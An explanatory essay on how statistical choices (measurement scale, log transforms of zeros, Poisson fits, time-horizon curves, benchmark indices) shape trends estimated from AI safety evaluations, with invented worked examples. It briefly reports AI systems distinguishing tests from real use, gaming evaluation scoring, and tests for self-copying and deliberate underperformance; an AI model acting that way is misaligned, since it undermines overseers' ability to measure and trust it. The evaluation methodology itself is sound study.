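# How Modelling Choices Affect the Detection of Trends in AI Safety Evaluation Results

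## What a trend in evaluation results is and how it is estimated

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system (a released AI model such as GPT-5) can do, or tends to do, that could cause harm. A trend in evaluation results is the systematic change in results across systems' release dates, as distinct from the scatter between individual systems. Governments, developers and researchers use trends to judge whether AI systems are becoming more capable, more dangerous or safer. Analysts estimate a trend by fitting a line to data points, often fewer than twenty. The line depends partly on choices that the data do not determine, such as which systems to include and what scale to measure change on.

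### What the evaluations measure

*Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of the field, separates capabilities (what a system can do when testers push it to its limits) from propensities (how it tends to behave by default). Capability tests make up most of the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government testing of more than 30 systems in areas such as hacking, chemistry and biology, and autonomous operation. In the Institute's tests of the skills a system would need to copy itself onto other computers, success rates rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. A propensity test might count how often a system deceives its user, in which case a downward trend is an improvement.

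Both kinds of test produce a set of attempts with outcomes. The best-documented method for estimating a trend line from such outcomes comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a non-profit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave each system 170 tasks, which take skilled people from a second to 30 hours, and ran each task about eight times. They scored every attempt as pass or fail, setting the pass mark at human performance for tasks with graded scores.

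Next they turned the outcomes into one number per system. The simplest is the average pass rate, which still requires choosing how to weight the tasks. Kwa and colleagues divided each task's weight by the square root of the number of tasks in its family, so that 16 tasks from one family count as much as four unrelated tasks. Their main measure is the time horizon, the human task length at which a system's estimated chance of success crosses 50%. They plotted each horizon against the date the developer announced the system, and fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the horizons.

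Eight attempts at each of 170 tasks make 1,360 attempts per system, which together give a single point for fitting the trend line. More attempts make that point more precise but do not add another.

### The trend equations

The simplest trend is a straight line plus error:

$$y_i = a + b\,t_i + e_i$$

Here $y_i$ is the result of system $i$, $t_i$ is its release date, $a$ is the level at date zero, and $b$ is the slope, the change in the result per unit of time. If a pass rate has a slope of 10 points per year, a line at 30% reaches 50% two years later. The error $e_i$ is the part of the result that the release date does not predict. The residual is the observed result minus the value on the fitted line, so a system that scores 47% where the line stands at 50% has a residual of −3 points. The usual method, least squares, chooses the $a$ and $b$ that minimize the sum of the squared residuals.

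Time horizons have grown from seconds to hours, and a straight line through the raw values would fit them badly. Analysts therefore fit a log-linear trend (error term omitted):

$$\log y = a + b\,t$$

Equal steps in the logarithm are equal factors in $y$, so $y$ now grows by the same factor in every unit of time. The doubling time $T$ is the wait until $y$ becomes $2y$, which adds $\log 2$ to the left-hand side. On the right-hand side, waiting $T$ adds $bT$. Hence

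$$bT = \log 2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T = \frac{\log 2}{b}$$

The logarithms can have any base, as long as both use the same one. If the slope is negative, the same formula with its sign reversed gives a halving time. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to 2025, or growth by a factor of about 3.4 per year.

Four invented systems show the arithmetic. With logarithms to base 2, one unit is one doubling.

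| Release (years from start) | Time horizon | log₂ of horizon | Fitted line | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 min | 1 | 1.1 | −0.1 |
| 1 | 8 min | 3 | 2.7 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 16 min | 4 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 | 64 min | 6 | 5.9 | +0.1 |

Least squares gives a slope of 1.6 doublings per year, so the doubling time is 1/1.6 of a year, or 7.5 months.

"Log-linear" has two uses in this literature. The critical post *How to game the METR plot* applies it to the growth of time horizons over the years. In the discussion below the post, a METR employee uses "log-linear fit" for a curve in which one system's chance of success falls linearly with the logarithm of task length. Kwa and colleagues fitted a line of this second kind, which does not involve release dates, to success rates averaged over all systems. It drops about 7 percentage points with each doubling of task length. From here on, "log-linear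 trend" refers only to change over time.

### How uncertain the line is

The standard error of an estimate is its typical distance from the true value across repeated samples. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a pass rate $p$ on $n$ independent tasks as $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. If a system passes 60 of 100 tasks, its pass rate has a standard error of 4.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, here 50% to 70%. Intervals built this way contain the true value in 95% of repeated samples.

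The formula assumes that tasks are independent, which is not true of many tests. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller computed a standard error of 0.44 when he ignored the grouping and 1.34 when he allowed for it. The "true value" can also be defined in more than one way. *New Report*, a February 2026 summary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals are broader for the wider population, so two systems can differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

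A slope also has a standard error, which depends on the size of the residuals and the spread of the dates. In the invented series it is 0.14 doublings per year. With only four points, the 95% interval extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the estimate instead of 1.96, so it runs from 1.0 to 2.2 doublings per year. This corresponds to a doubling time of between 5.4 and 12 months.

A significance test gives the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as far from zero as the one observed if the true slope were zero. This probability, called the p-value, is about 0.008 for the slope of 1.6, which lies 11 standard errors from zero. By convention, analysts call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

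Published intervals account for different sources of random variation. Kwa and colleagues report an interval of 166 to 240 days around their estimate of 207 days. They used a bootstrap, in which a computer redraws the data at random with repetition (first task families, then tasks, then attempts), refits the line, and repeats this 10,000 times. The interval holds the middle 95% of the results. Because all systems face the same tasks, a draw of unusually hard tasks lowers every horizon but changes the slope little, so Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single horizon. The intervals for individual horizons are wide. In its January release of an enlarged task suite, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

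*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), an analysis of coding agents and the software business, instead redraws the AI systems and keeps METR's tasks fixed, so its intervals reflect which systems happen to be in the series. Neither method's intervals account for the choice of equation or scale. Writing for METR (2026) on the measure's limits, a main author of the original paper complained that many people overstate its precision.

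Cross-validation judges a statistical model (an equation with unknown numbers that an analyst estimates from data) by how well it predicts data left out of the fit. A line fitted to the three oldest of the four invented systems predicts a horizon of 51 minutes for the newest, against an actual 64. A flat line at the average of those three predicts 6 minutes, so on this evidence the sloping line is a much better description. Its error is still three times the residual in the table, because the full fit included the newest system. METR (2026), in a March note on its modelling assumptions, leaves out whole families of tasks at a time, since near-duplicates left in the fit would make the omitted tasks too easy to predict. *The Customer Is the Builder* splits the data by date instead, fitting a line only to earlier systems and comparing it with the results of later ones. This check is more relevant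 to a trend, because forecasts also use earlier results to predict later ones.

### Detected, not detected, shown absent

Suppose an analyst studying a pass rate has decided in advance that a change of less than 3 points a year is too small to matter. If the 95% interval for the slope runs from 4 to 10 points a year, the analyst has detected a trend. If it runs from −4 to 12, the analyst has not detected a trend, but the data are compatible with both no change and a rise of 12 points a year. If it runs from −1 to 2, every value is smaller than the 3-point margin, and the analyst has shown that a meaningful trend is absent. This last procedure is called an equivalence test. A non-significant result without such a margin does not show that a meaningful trend is absent. An interval from 1 to 2 excludes zero but stays within the margin, so the analyst has detected a trend that is too small to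 matter.

The middle case is the easiest to misread, because "no significant increase" sounds like "no increase". Suppose an older system passes 60 of 100 tasks and a newer one passes 70 of another 100. Miller's formula for a difference gives a standard error of 6.7 points, so the gap is only 1.5 standard errors and the interval runs from −3 to 23 points. With the same pass rates on 1,000 tasks each, the gap would be 4.7 standard errors, because the larger test has more power, meaning a higher probability of detecting a real change of that size.

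Kwa and colleagues found little evidence that trends are slower on more realistic tasks, but were careful to add that they could not rule out meaningfully slower trends on the work that automating software engineering would require. The UK AI Security Institute also reports a non-detection when it writes that there is not yet evidence of systems spontaneously trying to copy themselves or to underperform on purpose.

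Grey and Segerie argue that a test can confirm that a system has a particular capability but can never prove that it lacks one. The absence of a trend is easier to establish, within a margin and for the tasks tested, given enough data. The restriction to tested tasks has become more important because systems now more often distinguish tests from real use, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the second International AI Safety Report. A flat trend in test results may therefore be poor evidence about behaviour outside tests.

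### Where the analyst has to choose

In the order in which the data pass through them, the main decisions are these:

1. **Tasks.** Which tasks to include, how to weight them and how to rate their difficulty. When METR went from 170 to 228 tasks, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, though the two sets of systems also differed a little.
2. **Running the system.** The software around it, its computing budget, the number of attempts. METR moved to new test software in January 2026 and compared five systems on both versions; two of them had scored significantly higher on the old one.
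3. **Scoring.** Where the pass mark lies, and what to do with attempts that game the scoring. METR's reviewers check suspect attempts by hand and may re-score them.
4. **One number per system.** An average pass rate or a time horizon, and for a horizon the equation behind it. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake at this step, and the horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%.
5. **Systems and dates.** Every release, or only those that set a record. The lines in the UK AI Security Institute's charts follow the best result so far. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page with its current results, warns readers not to treat the list as a complete record of the most capable systems.
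6. **Scale.** Percentage points, logarithms, or log-odds (the logarithm of the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen).
7. **Line.** Its shape, its starting date, and any date at which its slope may change.
8. **Error.** How much weight each point gets, and which sources of chance the interval covers.
9. **Verdict.** The significance level, and the smallest change that matters.

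A specification is one complete set of such choices. Even two options at each of the nine steps give 512 specifications. Analysts sometimes display the estimates from many specifications in order of size, as a specification curve. Some choices have little effect on the estimated trend. When Kwa and colleagues raised the required success rate from 50% to 80%, the horizons became four to six times shorter, but the doubling time only changed from 207 to 204 days.

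### Forecasts and safety thresholds

Extrapolation magnifies small differences in slope. Kwa and colleagues asked when time horizons would reach one working month, or 167 hours. OpenAI's o3, the most capable system in their data, had a time horizon of about 110 minutes, so 6.5 doublings remained. Those doublings would take 3.7 years from o3's release in April 2025 at 207 days each, but about 2.5 years at 143 days each, their estimate from the systems of 2024 alone. The starting point also matters. Because o3 lies above the long-run line, extrapolating from the line gives a later date for reaching one working month than counting from o3 does, with a central estimate of mid-2029.

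The newest systems strongly affect the estimated slope because they are at the end of the series, and they are now also the hardest to measure. Since May 2026, METR's results page has included a notice that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *The Customer Is the Builder* extends its fitted lines to 2,000 hours, a working year, and omits systems above 16 hours from the fit. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the length of cyber tasks systems can complete doubles roughly every eight months, and it tells readers not to treat its report as a forecast.

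Safety policy depends on the same slopes. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Under such frameworks, a test result showing that a system has reached a set level of dangerous capability can trigger stricter safeguards or a halt. The trend indicates how soon systems may reach the next such level and how often to test. Between two tests six months apart, a time horizon that doubles every 207 days grows by a factor of 1.8. If it doubles every 89 days, which is METR's January 2026 estimate for the period since 2024, it grows by a factor of 4.2, and a safety margin that allows for only one doubling between tests would be too small.

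## Percentages, logarithms and log-odds: the scale on which change is measured

Kwa and colleagues fitted their trend line to the logarithms of time horizons, while the UK AI Security Institute reported its self-copying results as percentages. Both choices are reasonable, but the same progress can look steady on one scale, slowing on another and stalled on a third.

### One series on four scales

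Suppose a developer releases one system a year, and testers send each system the same 200 prompts. Successive systems give harmful responses to 20%, 10%, 5% and 2.5% of the prompts. The table shows these rates on four scales. It uses natural logarithms, so each halving of the rate lowers its logarithm by 0.69.

| Scale | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
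| Harmful responses | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2.5% | −10, −5, −2.5 points |
| Logarithm of the harmful rate | −1.61 | −2.30 | −3.00 | −3.69 | −0.69, −0.69, −0.69 |
| Log-odds of a harmful response | −1.39 | −2.20 | −2.94 | −3.66 | −0.81, −0.75, −0.72 |
| Logarithm of the pass rate | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.05 | −0.03 | +0.12, +0.05, +0.03 |

The pass rate rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5% in successive years, so the harmful rate halves each year. Progress is slowing in percentage points, but the logarithm of the harmful rate falls by the same amount every year, and its log-odds fall almost steadily. The logarithm of the pass rate seems to stall, because a rise of 2.5 points is a small proportion of a number already close to 100.

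The scales give different results because the size of a one-percentage-point change on the logarithmic and log-odds scales depends on the starting rate. A small change $\Delta p$ in a rate $p$ changes the logarithm by about $\Delta p/p$ and the log-odds by about $\Delta p/[p(1-p)]$. A one-point change therefore shifts the log-odds by about 0.04 when the rate is 50% and 0.41 when it is 2.5%.

Counting harmless responses instead of harmful ones reverses the sign of the log-odds but leaves the size of every change the same. On a logarithmic scale, the same switch can make a steady trend look almost flat.

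The scale also affects whether an analyst detects a trend. A least-squares line through the percentages has a p-value of 0.04, just below the usual threshold of 0.05, because a straight line fits these points badly. On the log-odds scale, the p-value is 0.0004. With slightly more scatter, the trend would no longer be significant in percentage points but would still be clear in log-odds.

The forecasts also differ. When the lines are extended by a year, the one through the percentages predicts a harmful rate of −5% and the one through the logarithms of the pass rate predicts a pass rate of 106%, both of which are impossible. The other two lines predict harmful rates of about 1.2%.

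Percentage points are still the right unit for measuring how much harm the public has been spared. In a million conversations, a fall from 20% to 10% prevents 100,000 harmful responses, while a fall from 5% to 2.5% prevents 25,000. Ratios are more useful for judging whether each new round of safety training works as well as the last.

Analysts also have to choose a scale for the smallest change that matters. A threshold of 3 percentage points a year would exclude the last step of the series, even though that step halves the rate of harmful responses.

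### Floors, ceilings and widening gaps

A rate of 2.5% can fall by at most 2.5 percentage points. As any rate approaches 0% or 100%, changes in points have to shrink, whatever is happening to the systems. Scores near these limits also stop distinguishing between systems. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the original GPT and its substantially more capable successor GPT-2 would both score 0% on the very hard mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Similarly, o1 and o3 would probably both come close to full marks on the older language test WinoGrande.

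Scores often have an effective floor above 0% or a ceiling below 100%. Random guessing earns about 25% on a test with four options per question, and faulty answers in a benchmark may lower the maximum score. Switching to logarithms does not remove these limits. Suppose the automatic grader in the invented series catches every harmful response but also flags 2% of the harmless ones. The recorded rates become 21.6%, 11.8%, 6.9% and 4.5%. The first fall is now 45% and the last is 36%, so the false alarms make a steady halving look like a slowdown. Analysts can correct for this if they know the false-alarm rate, but otherwise they may conclude that safety training is having diminishing returns.

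Whether the gap between two developers is widening can also depend on the scale. Suppose the leading developer's pass rate on a test of hacking skills rises from 10% to 40%, while a competitor's rises from 2% to 16%. The gap widens from 8 percentage points to 24. But the leader goes from passing 5 times as many tasks as the competitor to passing 2.5 times as many, so the gap narrows as a ratio of pass rates. It also narrows in log-odds, from 1.7 to 1.25. As a ratio of failure rates, the gap widens, with the competitor going from failing 1.09 times as many tasks as the leader to failing 1.4 times as many.

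### When a rate reaches zero

Zero has no logarithm, so a system with no harmful responses cannot be shown on a logarithmic scale. Log-odds are undefined at both 0% and 100%. A common fix is to add a constant $c$ to every value and use $\log(y + c)$, but the result then depends heavily on $c$. For example, a fall from 1% to 0% has a size of $\log(2/1) = 0.69$ when $c$ is 1 percentage point, the same as a halving. With $c$ at 0.01 point, its size is $\log(1.01/0.01) = 4.6$, which is between six and seven halvings.

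Now add a fifth system to the invented series, one that gives no harmful response to any of the 200 prompts. The estimated rate of decline depends on how the analyst treats this system:

| Treatment of the fifth system | Estimated fall per year |
|---|---|
| Leave it out | 50% |
| $\log(y + c)$, with $c$ = 1 point | 51% |
| $\log(y + c)$, with $c$ = 0.01 point | 81% |
| Poisson regression (explained below) | 55% |

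The 81% comes almost entirely from one system, and there is little evidence about that system. If its true rate were 1.25%, which would be one more halving, a test of 200 prompts would still produce no harmful responses about 8% of the time.

*Logs with zeros?* (Chen and Roth, 2022) proves that no other formula solves the problem. The proof covers all functions that behave like a logarithm for large values but are also defined at zero. If the share of zeros changes, an analyst using any of them can obtain an effect of any size by changing the units, for instance from dollars to cents. Changing the units has the same effect on the estimate as changing $c$. The result extends to least-squares slopes, so it applies to trend lines. If later systems record zero more often than earlier ones, a small enough $c$ makes the trend as steep as the analyst likes.

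They also approximated the size of the distortion. Making $c$ a hundred times smaller changes the slope by about $\log 100 = 4.6$ times the slope of the share of non-zero results. In the five-system series, a line fitted to that share falls by 0.2 a year, so the approximation gives a change of 0.92 in the slope. The actual change is 0.94.

Chen and Roth replicated ten papers from the *American Economic Review* that had used a similar transformation. Multiplying the outcome by 100 changed the estimated effect by more than 100% in five of the papers and by less than 10% in only three. In those three, the share of zeros had barely changed.

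Their proof shows that when zeros are possible, no measure of change can be an average of individual changes, independent of units, and computable without further assumptions. They suggest three alternatives. The analyst can compare averages and express the difference as a percentage, state explicitly how much a move from zero to a positive value should count, or report separately how often the outcome is zero and how large it is when it isn't. For harmful behaviour, the last option is easy to explain: "three of the eight newest systems gave no harmful responses, and the rate among the others halved".

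### Unequal scatter and the Poisson alternative

Logarithms can mislead even when every value is positive. Suppose two older systems both give harmful responses to 10% of prompts, while two newer ones give them to 18% and 2%. The average is still 10%, and only the spread between systems has grown. But a log-linear analysis would show a 40% fall, because averaging the logarithms corresponds to taking the geometric mean, which drops from 10% to $\sqrt{18 \times 2} = 6$%.

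*The Log of Gravity* (Santos Silva and Tenreyro, 2006), an influential paper on trade between countries, showed that a least-squares line fitted to logarithms recovers the trend in the average only under strict conditions on the scatter, which real data seldom meet. In the paper's trade data, the logarithmic method estimated the effect of distance to be almost twice as large as the paper's preferred method did. It also implied that a shared colonial history nearly doubles trade, an effect the preferred method did not find.

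Evaluation results are prone to the same error because low rates are measured less precisely in relative terms. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 14% of the rate when the rate is 20%, but 44% when it is 2.5%, which is only five harmful responses. This noise lowers the expected logarithm of the measured rate by about 0.10 at 2.5% and 0.01 at 20%, so a log-linear line slightly exaggerates the decline even if the developer's systems otherwise follow the trend exactly.

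Their alternative is to fit the exponential curve to the original values, without taking logarithms. The estimates $a$ and $b$ solve two equations:

$$\sum_i \left(y_i - e^{a+bt_i}\right) = 0, \qquad \sum_i t_i\left(y_i - e^{a+bt_i}\right) = 0$$

The first makes the errors add up to zero, and the second makes them uncorrelated with the date. An observed rate of zero can be used like any other value. For the five-system series, the solution is a fall of 55% a year and a predicted rate of 0.9% for the newest system. The observed zero is less than one point below that prediction.

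These are also the equations of Poisson regression, a standard method for counts, so most statistical software can solve them. The data do not have to be counts. In a review fifteen years later, Santos Silva and Tenreyro stressed that the method only requires the curve for the average to be right, although the standard errors must then allow for unequal scatter. Standard errors of this kind are unreliable with only five or ten systems.

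Poisson regression suits some series better than others. It gives an error of one unit the same weight everywhere, so the largest values have the most influence on the slope. Rates of harmful responses are highest for the oldest systems, where testers can measure them well. Time horizons are longest for the newest systems, where the measurements are worst, and an error of an hour there would outweigh any error on systems whose horizons were a few seconds. Time horizons are also never zero in practice, so their logarithms are always defined, which is a good reason to keep using them.

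### Abrupt abilities

The best-known dispute about measurement scales in AI research began in 2022, when Wei and colleagues reported "emergent abilities", which small AI systems lack and larger ones suddenly have. If dangerous abilities appear this way, a smooth trend in past results gives little warning. In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied that many of the jumps resulted from how the abilities were scored.

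Suppose an answer consists of ten words, and a test gives credit only if all ten are right. If a system gets each word right with probability $p$, independently of the others, its expected score is $p^{10}$. As $p$ rises in equal steps through 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90%, the score goes from 0.1% to 0.6%, 3%, 11% and 35%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a simpler case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly with the logarithm of a system's size and the benchmark records only whether that score exceeds a threshold. The recorded result jumps from 0 to 1 when the score crosses the threshold, although nothing abrupt has happened to the system.

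When Schaeffer and his co-authors replotted published results with continuous measures, most of the jumps became smooth curves. According to the summary in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they still accepted that some real discontinuities could exist.

Later studies have found some abrupt improvements on continuous measures. Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), tested systems at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. Besides accuracy, they used two continuous measures: the probability that the system gave to the correct answer, and the Brier score, which is the squared error of its probabilities. All three improved abruptly once the pre-training loss (the system's error at predicting text) fell below a certain level. They also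 changed the horizontal axis of the usual graph from system size to loss.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments that repeatedly trained small systems on addition, changing only the random starting point. The experiments replaced all-or-nothing scoring with a continuous measure, the error on the worst single token (a word or piece of a word) in each answer. The results still fell into two clusters, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot be the whole explanation for the jumps. A review of research on the inner workings of AI systems, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

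These experiments vary model size or training, not release date, but the same scoring problem affects trends over time. If a benchmark gives credit only for complete solutions, steady progress over several years can look like a long flat period followed by a surge.

A smooth curve does not necessarily describe an ability more accurately than an abrupt one. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability still counts as emergent if it is abrupt on a pass-or-fail measure and gradual on a finer one. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) adds that the answer depends partly on what counts as mastering the task. A cyberattack that fails at its last step does no damage, so the pass-or-fail score may be the right one for judging present danger, though the finer score is more useful as an early warning.

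### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks

Since each benchmark has a floor and a ceiling, none can follow progress for long. The research organisation Epoch AI deals with this by placing many benchmarks on one latent scale, meaning a scale that analysts infer from results and cannot observe directly. The method behind its Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Ho and colleagues, who work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind. It resembles item response theory, a family of statistical methods that estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together. Here, however, the "items" are average scores on whole benchmarks:

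$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

$C_m$ is the capability of system $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and the slope $\alpha_b$ determines how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The S-shaped function $\sigma$ keeps every predicted score between 0% and 100%. Taking the log-odds of both sides gives

$$\log\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = \alpha_b(C_m - D_b)$$

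so the Index is a log-odds scale on which each benchmark has its own midpoint and its own stretch.

An invented example shows how two benchmarks can be placed on the same scale. System A scores 88% on an easy benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1. The log-odds of 88% are 2, so A's capability is 2. On a harder benchmark A scores 50%, where the log-odds are 0, so that benchmark's difficulty must also be 2. System B has never taken the easy benchmark but scores 73% on the hard one, where the log-odds are 1. If the hard benchmark's slope is 1, B's capability is 3. If the slope is 2, B's capability is only 2.5, and its lead over A is half as large. To estimate the slope, the analyst needs other systems that have taken both benchmarks.

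Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible system-benchmark pairs. They estimated each system's capability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope together by least squares. The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so they set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1, which put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. On Epoch's published Index, which uses different units, GPT-5 scores 150.

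On the original scale, the most capable systems improved by 0.55 units a year, in roughly a straight line. Scores on this scale also predict time horizons quite well through the formula $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, so a gain of 0.55 units multiplies the predicted time horizon by about 7.6. Much the same improvement therefore appears as steady progress on the original scale and as exponential growth in time horizons.

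The estimated pace depends little on which benchmarks are included. When Ho and colleagues dropped random subsets of them, 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64 units a year. The shape of the curve is harder to justify from the data. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which they also tried, predicted omitted scores about as well as the S-curve. A rise from 5% to 15% represents the same gain in capability as a rise from 45% to 55% on the cut-off line, but three times the gain on the S-curve.

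They also acknowledge that one number can't fully describe capability. Claude systems, for example, did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse than predicted on one that tests the use of images. How benchmarks are divided also matters, since splitting one into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Whether the intervals mean anything

If the Index shows one of a straight line or an exponential curve and the time horizons show the other, it is unclear how fast capability is growing. According to one objection, this question has no definite answer, because benchmark scores only rank systems.

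If one system correctly answers 60% of a set of chemistry questions and another answers 40%, the first probably has more knowledge of chemistry, but not necessarily one and a half times as much. We could compare amounts of knowledge only if the score measured skill at answering such questions almost exactly, and if that skill were almost the same thing as knowledge of chemistry. Ranking the systems requires only that the score tends to rise with skill, and skill with knowledge.

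If scores establish only the order of the systems, "acceleration" has no fixed meaning. Suppose three yearly releases score 1, 2 and 3, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores keeps the same ranking but gives 1, 4 and 9, so progress appears to accelerate. Taking square roots also keeps the ranking but gives 1, 1.41 and 1.73, so progress appears to slow down.

The Index avoids this freedom by assuming that all benchmarks have the same score curve, only shifted and stretched. There is no strong reason to expect this to hold across chess puzzles, science questions and programming tasks. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the data determine little more than the order of the systems.

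Time horizons have a real unit, the minute, but minutes of human work are not obviously units of capability. METR's later estimates are 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the time horizon, this one upgrade would be a greater advance than all AI progress up to and including Opus 4.5, which few people believe. The time people need for a task may itself grow exponentially with the task's difficulty. The logarithm of the horizon would then be closer to capability, and the exponential trend would reflect how human working time grows with difficulty as much as it reflects AI progress.

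The Index and time horizons both suggest that progress sped up in 2024, but the objection also makes their agreement weaker evidence, because the two measures may not be independent. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the systems available at the time. If newer tests reward step-by-step reasoning more than older ones do, both measures could have started rising faster when systems trained for such reasoning appeared, even if capability in a wider sense grew no faster than before.

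A defender of the Index can respond as an economist would, by checking whether the speed-up persists under different assumptions. One could refit the Index with several other curves, score each system only on benchmarks older than the system, or let slopes differ between benchmarks that came before the system and those that came after. If the speed-up disappeared in such a test, that would count heavily against it. If it persisted, the sceptic would still have a point, because replacing one common curve with another does not test whether the benchmarks share a curve at all.

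Simulations could address that remaining doubt. An analyst could give each benchmark a different curve and measure how large the differences must be to create a false acceleration. If small differences are enough, the acceleration is doubtful. If the differences must be far larger than any in the actual scores, the objection is still logically correct but matters little in practice.

The objection is also weaker for results that matter in their own right. The number of harmful responses per thousand is a count with a true zero and equal steps, so the claim that it fell faster last year than the year before has a definite meaning, though the further claim that the system became "safer" at a faster pace is still undefined.

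### Claims that hold on any scale

Some conclusions do not change under any change of scale that keeps the systems in order, including which of two systems scored higher, whether a release set a record, and when a system first reached a given level. The median system also stays the same, at least when the number of systems is odd. If one developer reaches another's level nine months later, the delay is nine months on any such scale.

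Some comparisons of speed also hold on any scale. If one developer took twelve months to get from the level of GPT-4 to the level of GPT-5 and another took six, the second improved faster over that range. Comparing one developer's speed over two different ranges, however, requires a judgement about how large each range is.

Whether growth is steady or accelerating, and whether a gap is widening, depends on the scale. Whether an average rises or falls can also depend on it. If the two newer systems in the earlier example had harmful rates of 19% and 2% instead of 18% and 2%, the average rate would have risen from 10% to 10.5%, but the average of the logarithms would still have fallen.

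An analyst can test for a trend without choosing a scale by using only the order of the results, but this test has less power. If four systems are equally likely to appear in any order, the chance that each has a lower harmful rate than the one before is 1 in 24. A two-sided test also counts an unbroken rise, which doubles the probability and gives a p-value of 0.08. Even the unbroken decline from 20% to 2.5% is therefore not significant, although the same four results gave a p-value of 0.0004 on the log-odds scale. The fifth system's rate of zero has no logarithm, but it still ranks as the lowest result, and including it reduces the p-value to 0.017.

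## From task results to one number per system: the success curve behind time horizons

METR infers a time horizon by fitting a curve to a system's passes and failures. Several ways of fitting the curve are reasonable, and the choice often matters most for the newest systems.

### From attempts to a curve

The current suite has 228 tasks in 79 families, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. To estimate how long a task takes people, METR pays skilled professionals to do it, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR lacked usable timings for 29% of the tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. Each AI system then attempts every task, usually six to eight times.

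METR assumes that the odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{h}{\ell}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of success, $\ell$ is the human time for the task, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon. When $\ell = h$, the odds of success are 1, so $p$ is 50%. The exponent $\beta$ sets how steep the curve is. Each doubling of $\ell$ divides the odds by $2^\beta$, which is 2 when $\beta = 1$ and about 1.5 when $\beta = 0.6$.

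For each system separately, a computer finds the $h$ and $\beta$ that make the observed results most probable, by maximizing

$$\sum_i w_i\left[S_i\log p_i + (1-S_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

where $S_i$ is the share of attempts at task $i$ that passed and $w_i$ is the weight that keeps large task families from dominating. In the March note for METR, the statistician Alexander Barry found that removing these weights changes the horizons by less than 10%.

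The same curve gives the horizon at any other success rate. At 80% the odds are 4, and solving for the task length gives

$$\ell_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If the 50% horizon is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours with a steepness of 0.6 and about 2.1 hours with a steepness of 0.8.

The four- to sixfold gap between Kwa and colleagues' 50% and 80% horizons corresponds to a steepness between 1 and 0.77. Recent curves are flatter. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's published attempts, gives estimates that imply a steepness of 0.79 for GPT-5 and 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6. By these estimates, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.8 from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6, but the 80% horizon grew by only 1.6. Whether reliability is falling behind, as this suggests, depends on whether the differences in steepness are real. If all systems had the same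 steepness, the ratio between the two horizons would be constant and both would have the same doubling time.

### How an error in the horizons reaches the trend

Multiplying every horizon by the same constant adds the same amount to every logarithm. The trend line moves up or down, but its slope and the doubling time stay the same. For instance, METR thinks its human times are probably too long because its contractors know less about the work than an employee would. If the contractors take three times as long as an employee at every task length, every horizon is three times too long, but the doubling time is still correct. The date at which the line reaches a given threshold changes by $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, doubling times.

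An error in the newest system alone does change the slope. Lowering one horizon by 30% removes $\log_2(1/0.7) = 0.51$ doublings. If $\Delta y_i$ is the change in the logarithm of system $i$'s horizon, the slope of the trend changes by

$$\Delta b = \frac{(t_i-\bar t)\,\Delta y_i}{\sum_j (t_j-\bar t)^2}$$

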